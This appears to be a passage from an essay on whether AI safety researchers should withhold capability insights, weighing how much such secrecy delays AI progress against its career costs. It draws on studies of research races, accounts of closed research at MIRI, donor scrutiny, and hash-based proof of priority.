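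Models also did worse when progress was harder to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. A scientist looking for an unfamiliar idea usually has no score to work with either, because nobody has defined one yet.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could foresee what human researchers would do. It gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The models were about as good as human research communities at identifying broad directions, but far behind on concrete approaches. A capability insight is usually a concrete approach. For example, many people and models may know that language models should handle longer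 texts, but not know which change to the network would achieve it.

For now, AI probably greatly shortens the time until someone else finds a withheld idea if the idea combines or tunes published methods, and shortens it much less if the idea needs something new. The nanoGPT record already includes four recent improvements that people made with the help of AI systems. If a safety researcher finds an ordinary training trick this month, an agent may be able to find it too by trying a few hundred variations over a weekend.

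Developers have also had more ideas than they could test, so some good ideas went untested. Better forecasts of results would make this less common, because a company could sort through a long list of ideas and test only the promising ones. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and found that the best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a simple guess and the limit set by random variation.

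Anyone withholding an idea now has to consider whether the models of 2027, as well as today's, could find it. An idea that others would take 24 months to find at the current pace of research would take them only about 15 if that pace doubled every year. Estimates of this time based on past decades, or even on o1, are therefore likely to be too long for the kinds of ideas AI can find.

### A six-week delay in training

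No AI company has run an experiment on withheld ideas, but the AI Futures Project has modeled a related case, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining. Lifland reports a median delay of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic's staff and their AI agents keep improving algorithms while pretraining is delayed, so a model that begins training in January should be better than one that began in November. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the estimate. The estimate also comes from a model that relies on the project's assumptions about how much AI helps with research and how that help will grow, which nobody can yet check.

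In the same model, AI progress slows much more if companies must wait before using new AI systems for research, mainly because the wait applies again to every new system. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, far longer than the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland's own estimates for waiting periods assume that they start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers can continue with the previous system, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that measures to pace development might provide an extra year or two.

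Withholding one idea is more like the postponement than the waiting period, since it temporarily removes one input to research and leaves the rest alone. The comparison is loose, because an idea may be much harder to replace than six weeks of pretraining. But if a frontier company loses only a few days by stopping its main training run for six weeks, a safety researcher should not expect to gain months by withholding a minor improvement.

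### Small delays added together

A defender of withholding can accept all this and reply that many researchers might hold back many ideas. The small delays may then add up, as Leake argued in 2024 that small harms do.

The simple model shows roughly how far. Suppose safety researchers produce a share *q* of all algorithmic progress, and that each idea they withhold stays secret for *r* months. At any time, the field lacks their contributions from the last *r* months, so it is *q* × *r* months behind. As others find the old secrets, new ones replace them, and the field stays behind by the same amount for as long as the practice continues. With invented figures:

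| Share of progress withheld | Time before others find each idea | Resulting delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 months | 2 days |
| 5% | 12 months | 18 days |
| 25% | 24 months | 6 months |

The delay does not depend on how fast the field is moving. It would be somewhat longer if the missing ideas would have led to others, and shorter if other people find different methods that do the same job. Safety researchers outside the leading companies probably produce a very small share of algorithmic progress, so on this calculation, if they all withheld their ideas, they would delay progress by days or perhaps weeks. A six-month delay would require cooperation from the people who produce a large part of the progress, most of whom work for companies that want to use their ideas.

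### Ideas that few people are looking for

Withholding an idea is most likely to slow AI progress when the idea is one of the rare ones with a large effect. If *D* is four months, an idea that makes training ten times as efficient is worth 13 months, and it may stay unknown for years if hardly anyone else is working on the problem. A few such ideas could matter more than hundreds of small ones. Suppose one in a hundred withheld ideas delays powerful AI by 13 months and the rest have no effect. The average delay is then about four days per idea, which is substantial if the researcher loses little by keeping quiet.

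This average supports a general policy of caution, because a researcher may not know which of her ideas is important. Soares made a similar argument when he said that MIRI could not predict where its insights would lead. But the average depends almost entirely on the guess of one in a hundred. If the true figure is one in ten thousand, the average delay falls to about an hour.

Withholding an idea also slows progress only if other people would have used it. Developers mostly ignore untested theories from unknown researchers, so the case for withholding is stronger when the researcher has already shown that the idea works or is well known enough for developers to test it themselves.

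A rare idea can also become common suddenly, as the idea of a nuclear chain reaction did once physicists heard about fission. A surprising result from a new AI model could likewise popularize a neglected theory of how neural networks learn.

The transformer is probably the best example of an idea whose secrecy could have made a large difference to AI. Google's researchers published it in June 2017, and it seems to account for most of the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Others might have found it within a year or two, since translation systems had used attention since 2014 and several groups wanted networks that could process a whole sentence at once. But they might not have realised how good it was, because its advantage over older networks was much smaller at the scale of 2017 than at later scales. Google's researchers could not see the larger advantage either. They presented the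 transformer mainly as a better and faster way to translate between languages, so they had no obvious reason to keep it secret.

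## What withholding costs the researcher

Withholding a typical idea probably delays AI very little, so the decision often depends on how much the researcher would lose by staying silent. Even a small chance of a useful delay may be worth taking if she would lose almost nothing, but a researcher who loses her career in the field also loses the chance to do years of further safety work.

### Papers as evidence of ability

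Employers can't observe research ability directly, so they judge applicants largely by their publications. A paper lets strangers check the author's work, and publishing first shows that she didn't just copy someone else's result. Scientists call being first "priority" and compete fiercely for it. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1957 that recognition was practically the only property right a scientist had in a result (quoted in Hill and Stein, 2025, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*). Few scientists can sell a basic discovery, so their reward has to be credit rather than profit.

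An invented example shows how an empty record looks to an employer. Suppose 30% of applicants for a research job are very able. Over two years, a very able researcher has a 60% chance of getting a publishable result and anyone else has a 15% chance. An employer should then think an applicant 63% likely to be very able if they have a published result and 17% likely if they don't.

To an employer, a researcher who found something important and withheld it looks just like one who found nothing. Mentioning a secret result helps little, because someone who found nothing could claim one too. Even if half of everyone with a result kept it secret, and employers knew this, an applicant with an empty record would still be only 24% likely to be very able.

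### Scientists who come second

Hill and Stein measured what scientists lose when a rival publishes first. This is hard to measure in most fields because two teams rarely work on exactly the same question, and the losers often abandon their project without leaving a record. Hill and Stein avoided both problems by using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require scientists to upload a structure to the archive before publishing a paper on it. The archive records the upload date but hides the data until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same structure while both are hidden, neither can have copied the other's data from the archive.

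Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. They compared the teams whose structures came out first with the teams that came second. This comparison would exaggerate the penalty for losing if the winners were simply better scientists. But the outcomes were hard to predict, with obscure teams beating famous ones as well as the reverse, and Hill and Stein adjusted for measurable differences between the teams.

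Losing teams were 2.6% less likely to publish and nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Their papers received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of the two papers' combined total. Most of the citation gap came from differences in which journals accepted the papers. Among papers in the same journal, the gap was only 4%.

The effect on careers lasted longer. Five years later, scientists from losing teams were about 6% less likely to be adding structures to the archive and 2% less likely to be publishing in the life sciences at all. Their later work received 20% fewer citations, with a drop of 34% for novices and 16% for veterans. Keeping quiet is therefore probably also riskier for a newcomer to AI safety than for someone well known.

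Even the winners' share of citations depended on reputation. A famous laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of their combined citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a famous one received only 46%, less than the runner-up.

Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who greatly overestimated the danger:

| | Scientists' average estimate | Hill and Stein's data |
|---|---|---|
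| Chance that a rival publishes first after one has submitted a paper | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost | 59% | 21% |

Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, that scientists think the costs are catastrophic when they probably aren't. AI researchers may have similar fears about delaying a paper. If so, some may be publishing dangerous results early to avoid a loss that is probably smaller than they fear.

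### From coming second to never publishing

A researcher who never publishes an idea loses more than these figures suggest. Most losing teams still had a paper to show employers, and the losing papers received about 79 citations for every 100 the winners received. An unpublished idea receives none. The losing scientists also had other publications and had suffered only one setback, whereas a researcher on a closed project may have nothing to show for several years. Hill and Stein did not study anyone in that position, but if novices lose a third of their later citations after a single loss, several years without publishing at the start of a career are likely to do considerable damage.

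The study is more directly relevant to a researcher who keeps an idea private until somebody else publishes it. Some teams had finished their experiments but not yet uploaded a protein structure when a rival's paper came out. They took 1.4 years longer to upload than teams that were scooped at the last moment. Many used the time to add structures or analyse what the protein does, which recovered some of the lost credit. They needed this extra work because top journals rarely if ever accepted a paper that had been scooped before submission. A safety researcher who waits should therefore expect to lose more than 21% of her citations unless she can add something to the published idea.

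AI also differs from structural biology. A protein has one correct shape, so the second paper about it mostly confirms the first. Two papers on a training method may each contain something the other lacks. Hill and Stein suspect that having a single correct answer makes the penalty for publishing second larger in structural biology than in a field such as economics. But 80% of the biologists in their survey rarely or never shared findings before journal publication. AI researchers usually post a paper online as soon as they finish it, so a second team has less time to finish its own work before learning of the first.

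Giving up the race can also improve the work. In a companion study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that the most promising structures attracted more competition, and that scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. According to Kellogg Insight, teams in the most competitive races uploaded their findings two months sooner. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the resulting poor structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publication and priority. An institute that pays people to do research without publishing could therefore get better work, provided it has another way to notice bad work.

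### A year on a closed project

Thomas Kwa gave an unusually detailed account of closed safety research in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), an online conversation that several of his teammates joined. He started at MIRI in September 2022, after it had begun scaling back its alignment research. He worked there full time for about six months, then quarter time for another six. His team of mostly junior researchers was trying to understand how an idealised intelligent agent pursues goals. Soares advised them for about four hours a day, one week in every six.

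Soares didn't tell the team most of his detailed ideas because he thought the ideas were close to capability insights. According to Kwa, Soares saw some benefit in sharing them but reasoned that good researchers could do without them, and that the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. The researchers needed his approval to repeat anything he did tell them, but they could share their own ideas freely.

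This rule restricted only Soares's ideas, but it was hard to follow because the point of the project was to learn to think like him. Before sharing an idea, the researchers would have had to work out which of the ideas behind it were his. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything, so much of the team's own work stayed private too.

Kwa was underwhelmed by what the team produced. He blamed its inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with Soares, and he also thought the team had been too cautious about secrecy. The clearest harm from secrecy was late criticism. When the team finally discussed its work with Buck Shlegeris, formerly of MIRI, Shlegeris pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. A young researcher may lose more from spending months on a failing project than from not having a paper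 to show for it.

Kwa suggested that the team could have worked in public until its results became impressive and then gone private, since it was unlikely to make a breakthrough all at once. The team would have received criticism sooner, and each member would have had some published work. But outsiders can learn something from the switch to secrecy itself, as they did when American physicists stopped publishing on fission.

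Other members of the team were happier. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable. He said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life, though he agreed that the project had not solved any part of alignment. Peter Barnett was disappointed by the lack of progress but felt he had become much better at thinking about the problem. Vivek Hebbar was still working on a direction that he said he would not have found without Soares.

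People can learn a great deal on a closed project but come away with little proof of it. Kwa later looked for collaborators with some experience, such as a doctorate related to computer science or two papers at leading machine learning conferences, and a year on his former team would not have met that standard.

The year does not seem to have ruined anyone's prospects, though. Kwa was later lead author on METR's 2025 study of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and Barnett co-wrote MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They are able people in a small field where many employers know each other. Someone without those contacts would have more trouble explaining an empty year.

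A researcher whom MIRI funded but did not closely supervise reported no direct effect from the 2018 policy. They published nearly everything except some undeveloped early ideas, and dropped any line of work that seemed likely to increase risk. Choosing safe projects protects a career much better than doing dangerous ones in secret, but that choice is harder for someone whose most promising idea is dangerous.

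### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, after turning down a better-paid job at Google. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she described a workplace that became very secretive as its leaders grew more convinced that AGI was near. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, taught reasoning techniques and was closely connected to MIRI. Taylor left before MIRI announced its 2018 policy, so her account concerns the closed projects before it.

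She recalled instructions not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. This is a poor substitute for casual conversation, because the executive has to recognise useful connections between projects he may understand less well than the people doing them.

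People also discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, telling her that serious public discussion of the question would bring AI sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous they were. Such a post contains no method for building anything, so this restriction was much broader than withholding capability insights. Taylor added that the restrictions were hard to challenge because talking about them could seem like a breach.

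In October 2017 she became seriously mentally ill and spent time in hospital. She thought her working environment had contributed. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, commented on her post that she had left out the influence of a social circle critical of MIRI. The man he had placed at the centre of that circle disagreed, and after speaking to him, Alexander added that they were still trying to establish what had happened. An outsider cannot tell from the exchange what caused her illness.

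Alexander's comment still affected how readers judged the rest of her account. Readers' votes had given her post a score of more than 200 before the comment appeared. By the time she published a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), the post's score had fallen to 61 and the comment's had reached 382, and she wrote that people seemed to feel the comment had discredited her. But his argument was about her illness and had little bearing on whether colleagues could ask about each other's work.

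Soares wrote that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that she had misunderstood or misconstrued some of their conversations. He hesitated to reply because a former employer who disputes such accounts may discourage others from giving them. In the discussion of her follow-up, he called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted".

The two accounts of secrecy overlap a good deal. Soares recalled that several researchers wanted to do closed work and that staff argued at length about what it should cover, including whether people could reveal who was on a project. He remembered telling them to come to him if they had trouble, partly so they would stop debating privacy and return to research. Taylor remembered hearing the rule from above at a meeting and complaining about it, and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards. They disagree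 mainly about where the rule came from. Either way, researchers had to think about secrecy before asking an ordinary question.

Taylor does not regret taking the job. She had no reason to think that Google or a university would have been better for her career or her thinking, and she counted her work at MIRI on logical induction among her best research. MIRI published that work, so her later career is weak evidence of what happens to researchers whose best results stay secret.

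### Claims that nobody can check

A researcher who says she is withholding a dangerous insight is also implying that she was clever enough to find one. Even if she is sincere, she may overrate the idea, because believing it is dangerous is flattering and keeping it secret prevents others from finding its flaws.

Kwa's team had an extreme version of this problem. He said the reasoning behind its secrecy was roughly that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was valuable for both alignment and capability. The worry was that if the team talked about its work with other alignment researchers, this way of thinking might spread through the field, reach OpenAI and speed up AI. Kwa did not think there was enough evidence for this. He also argued that since the team was stuck, whatever it was hiding was probably not very dangerous.

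A forum commenter sensibly proposed that outsiders credit Soares and Yudkowsky with an unusually powerful way of thinking only as far as it is justified by their public writings and by the accounts of close colleagues whom the outsiders trust. Under this rule, researchers get no credit just for keeping something secret. The rule also favours people who already have good connections, since a newcomer may not know anyone who has seen the work.

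A former Conjecture researcher wanted a stricter standard. Under it, people would call an idea hazardous only if they had strong evidence that it advances capability more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and that it works in real systems at scale. The idea also could not already be reasonably well known or have particular value for safety. This standard would stop most idle claims about dangerous secrets.

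The main objection was that some dangerous ideas would fail the test. In a world with aeroplanes but no rockets, a new rocket fuel would not improve an aeroplane, and the first rockets would perform worse than existing aircraft for a long time. An important part of a new kind of AI might look equally useless. The objection is a sound reason for caution, but an idea that does not work yet gives outsiders very little reason to believe the person who calls it dangerous.

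Organisations face the same difficulty. In the discussion under *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, Taylor wrote that she did not believe MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public research, though she admitted that disillusionment might have influenced her view. She had left before MIRI did most of the private research. But MIRI could not show she was wrong without revealing at least some of that work to somebody.

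### What donors could see

In 2018, MIRI predicted that withholding its research would have drawbacks, including difficulty raising money. The problem appeared within weeks, when a donor who reviewed AI safety charities every year tried to assess MIRI by comparing its research papers with its budget. MIRI expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, but it had published almost nothing in 2018 apart from a few pieces such as an illustrated introduction to embedded agency.

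The reviewer accepted that some safety research should stay secret and thought MIRI might need to keep its own secret. But donors who fund anyone claiming to have important secrets will attract charlatans, while donors who refuse to fund secret work reward people for revealing dangerous ideas. A group that publishes nothing might have excellent secret results, or it might have failed, be fooling itself or be hiding misconduct. The reviewer did not accuse MIRI of failure, self-deception or misconduct.

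Information can also stay secret after people have stopped caring about it. The reviewer knew of something MIRI had decided not to publish in 2010 for similar reasons. It was still secret eight years later, and the reviewer wondered whether everyone had forgotten it.

MIRI still raised a lot of money. Its annual spending rose from about $1.9 million in 2017 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, by which time most of its research was internal. For 2020, MIRI reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from other contributors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund then awarded it another $563,000. In the same announcement, MIRI reported that its main closed project had largely failed.

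Part of MIRI's credibility came from earlier public work. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, largely because one reviewer was impressed by its logical induction result. A group that had worked in secret from the start would have had no such result to show. MIRI's funding is therefore good evidence that an established organisation can survive secrecy, but weak evidence that a new one could.

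MIRI still had about $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024 and had not held a fundraiser since 2019. In a comment on its 2024 update, a reader listed two papers and four media appearances and asked whether that was everything MIRI had done. An employee said there was more but agreed that the public output had been quite small. By then MIRI was hiring and training staff for its new policy and communications work, so secret research was no longer an obvious explanation for the small output.

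When MIRI held a fundraiser in late 2025 with a target of $6 million, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of its outputs and spending over several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested that MIRI give the hours spent, the general type of project, whether it was still running and any effects it had had. This suggestion was useful because such a list would tell donors a good deal without revealing how anything worked.

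A MIRI employee replied that people somewhat exaggerated the role of secrecy. MIRI had closed its research for fear of speeding up AI, but it had a different reason for not publishing exhaustive lists. It wanted the freedom to try strange projects with a small chance of success, without justifying each one in detail. The employee accepted that donors who wanted a specific, predictable product should give MIRI less.

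The commenter was not satisfied and asked which projects had succeeded, which had failed and what they showed about the team. Speaking personally, the employee counted MIRI's theoretical work on agents and its 2025 book as clear successes. The employee thought a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing, and that MIRI's private estimates of its projects' chances of success had been fairly accurate.

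MIRI could let outsiders check that last claim without revealing any research by publishing the probability it gave each project at the start and whether the project succeeded. If it had given 20 projects a 10% chance each, about two should have worked. Without such a record, donors have only the employee's impression. MIRI's reputation for secrecy probably also made the missing list easier to misread, since outsiders assumed MIRI was hiding dangerous research when it mostly wanted flexibility.

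### Confidential review

One partial remedy is to let a few trusted outsiders read the work and vouch for it. In 2018 the charity reviewer suggested that major donors could read MIRI's secret research and endorse it to smaller donors, though the reviewer knew of no such arrangement. A job applicant could similarly ask a respected scientist to read her unpublished results and write to employers about their quality.

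The added risk of a leak may be small, about 3% for three reviewers who are each 99% reliable. Finding suitable reviewers is the harder problem. People who share the organisation's views may be too generous, and others may not agree that the result needs to be secret. A reviewer who works on similar problems also can't forget what she has read, and may later be unsure whether an idea is her own.

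AI safety researchers have used confidential review at least informally. Kwa's team got valuable criticism from Shlegeris, although it came late and didn't improve the team's reputation. Conjecture planned to use outside reviewers but may never have done so.

### Proving the date with a hash

A researcher can also keep an idea private and prove later that she had it by a certain date. She uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters, and even a small change to the file gives a very different hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can compute a file's hash, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a hash to the file or to find two different files with the same hash.

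She would proceed as follows:

1. She writes a precise description of the idea, with any code and experimental results, and adds a long random string.
2. She computes *H* = SHA-256(*document* + *random string*), where + means joining the two together.
3. She publishes *H* somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or a public forum that other people archive.
4. When the idea is no longer dangerous, she reveals the document and the random string. Anyone can compute the hash again and see that it matches *H*.

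The random string stops people from working out the document's contents by guessing. Without it, a rival who suspected that the document contained one of a million short sentences could hash them all in about a second and look for a match. A 128-bit random string has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer trying a trillion per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to get through them.

Scientists did something similar long before computers. In 1676 the physicist Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he rearranged them into a Latin sentence stating his law of springs, that the extension is proportional to the force.

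A matching hash proves that the document existed by that date, but not that the idea was right or that she thought of it herself. She could publish many hashes and later reveal only the lucky guesses. If she hashed 20 speculative ideas, each with a 10% chance of being right, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would be right. To prevent this, she could number her hashes and promise to reveal every document eventually, but that promise is hard to keep if some of the ideas remain dangerous.

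The hash's biggest limitation is that it does almost nothing for her career until she reveals the document. An employer who sees 64 random-looking characters learns only that she has hashed something. She can show the employer the document in confidence, and the hash then proves its date, but the employer still has to judge its quality. A hash works much better if she is waiting for another group to publish, because she can reveal her document the same day and prove that she had the insight first, at no further risk.

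### Credit years later

An official archive can also record who had a result first. Szilard's secret patent fixed the date of his idea for a chain reaction, and it became public in 1949, after the war had left no doubt that the idea was important. Breit offered physicists a similar record for the papers they withheld, and the Protein Data Bank routinely does the same for structures withheld for a few months.

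Szilard needed a government's cooperation to keep his patent secret, because patents are normally public. An archive for AI safety would need custodians everyone trusted, and it would collect many dangerous ideas in one place. A hash avoids both problems because the researcher keeps the document herself.

Journals can also reduce what researchers lose by waiting. Hill and Stein report that some have begun to offer a grace period in which they still consider a paper after a rival has published the same result. An AI conference could do the same for authors who withheld a result for safety and can prove with a hash that they had it before the rival published. This would help only if someone else published the idea, and reviewers would have to decide whether safety was the real reason for the delay.

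No AI safety researcher is publicly known to have gained credit for a withheld capability insight through a hash or a secret patent. Credit of this kind often comes too late to help a career. The GCHQ cryptographers could wait decades for it because they had secure jobs at an agency that knew what they had done. A young safety researcher on a one-year grant may need to find another job within months.
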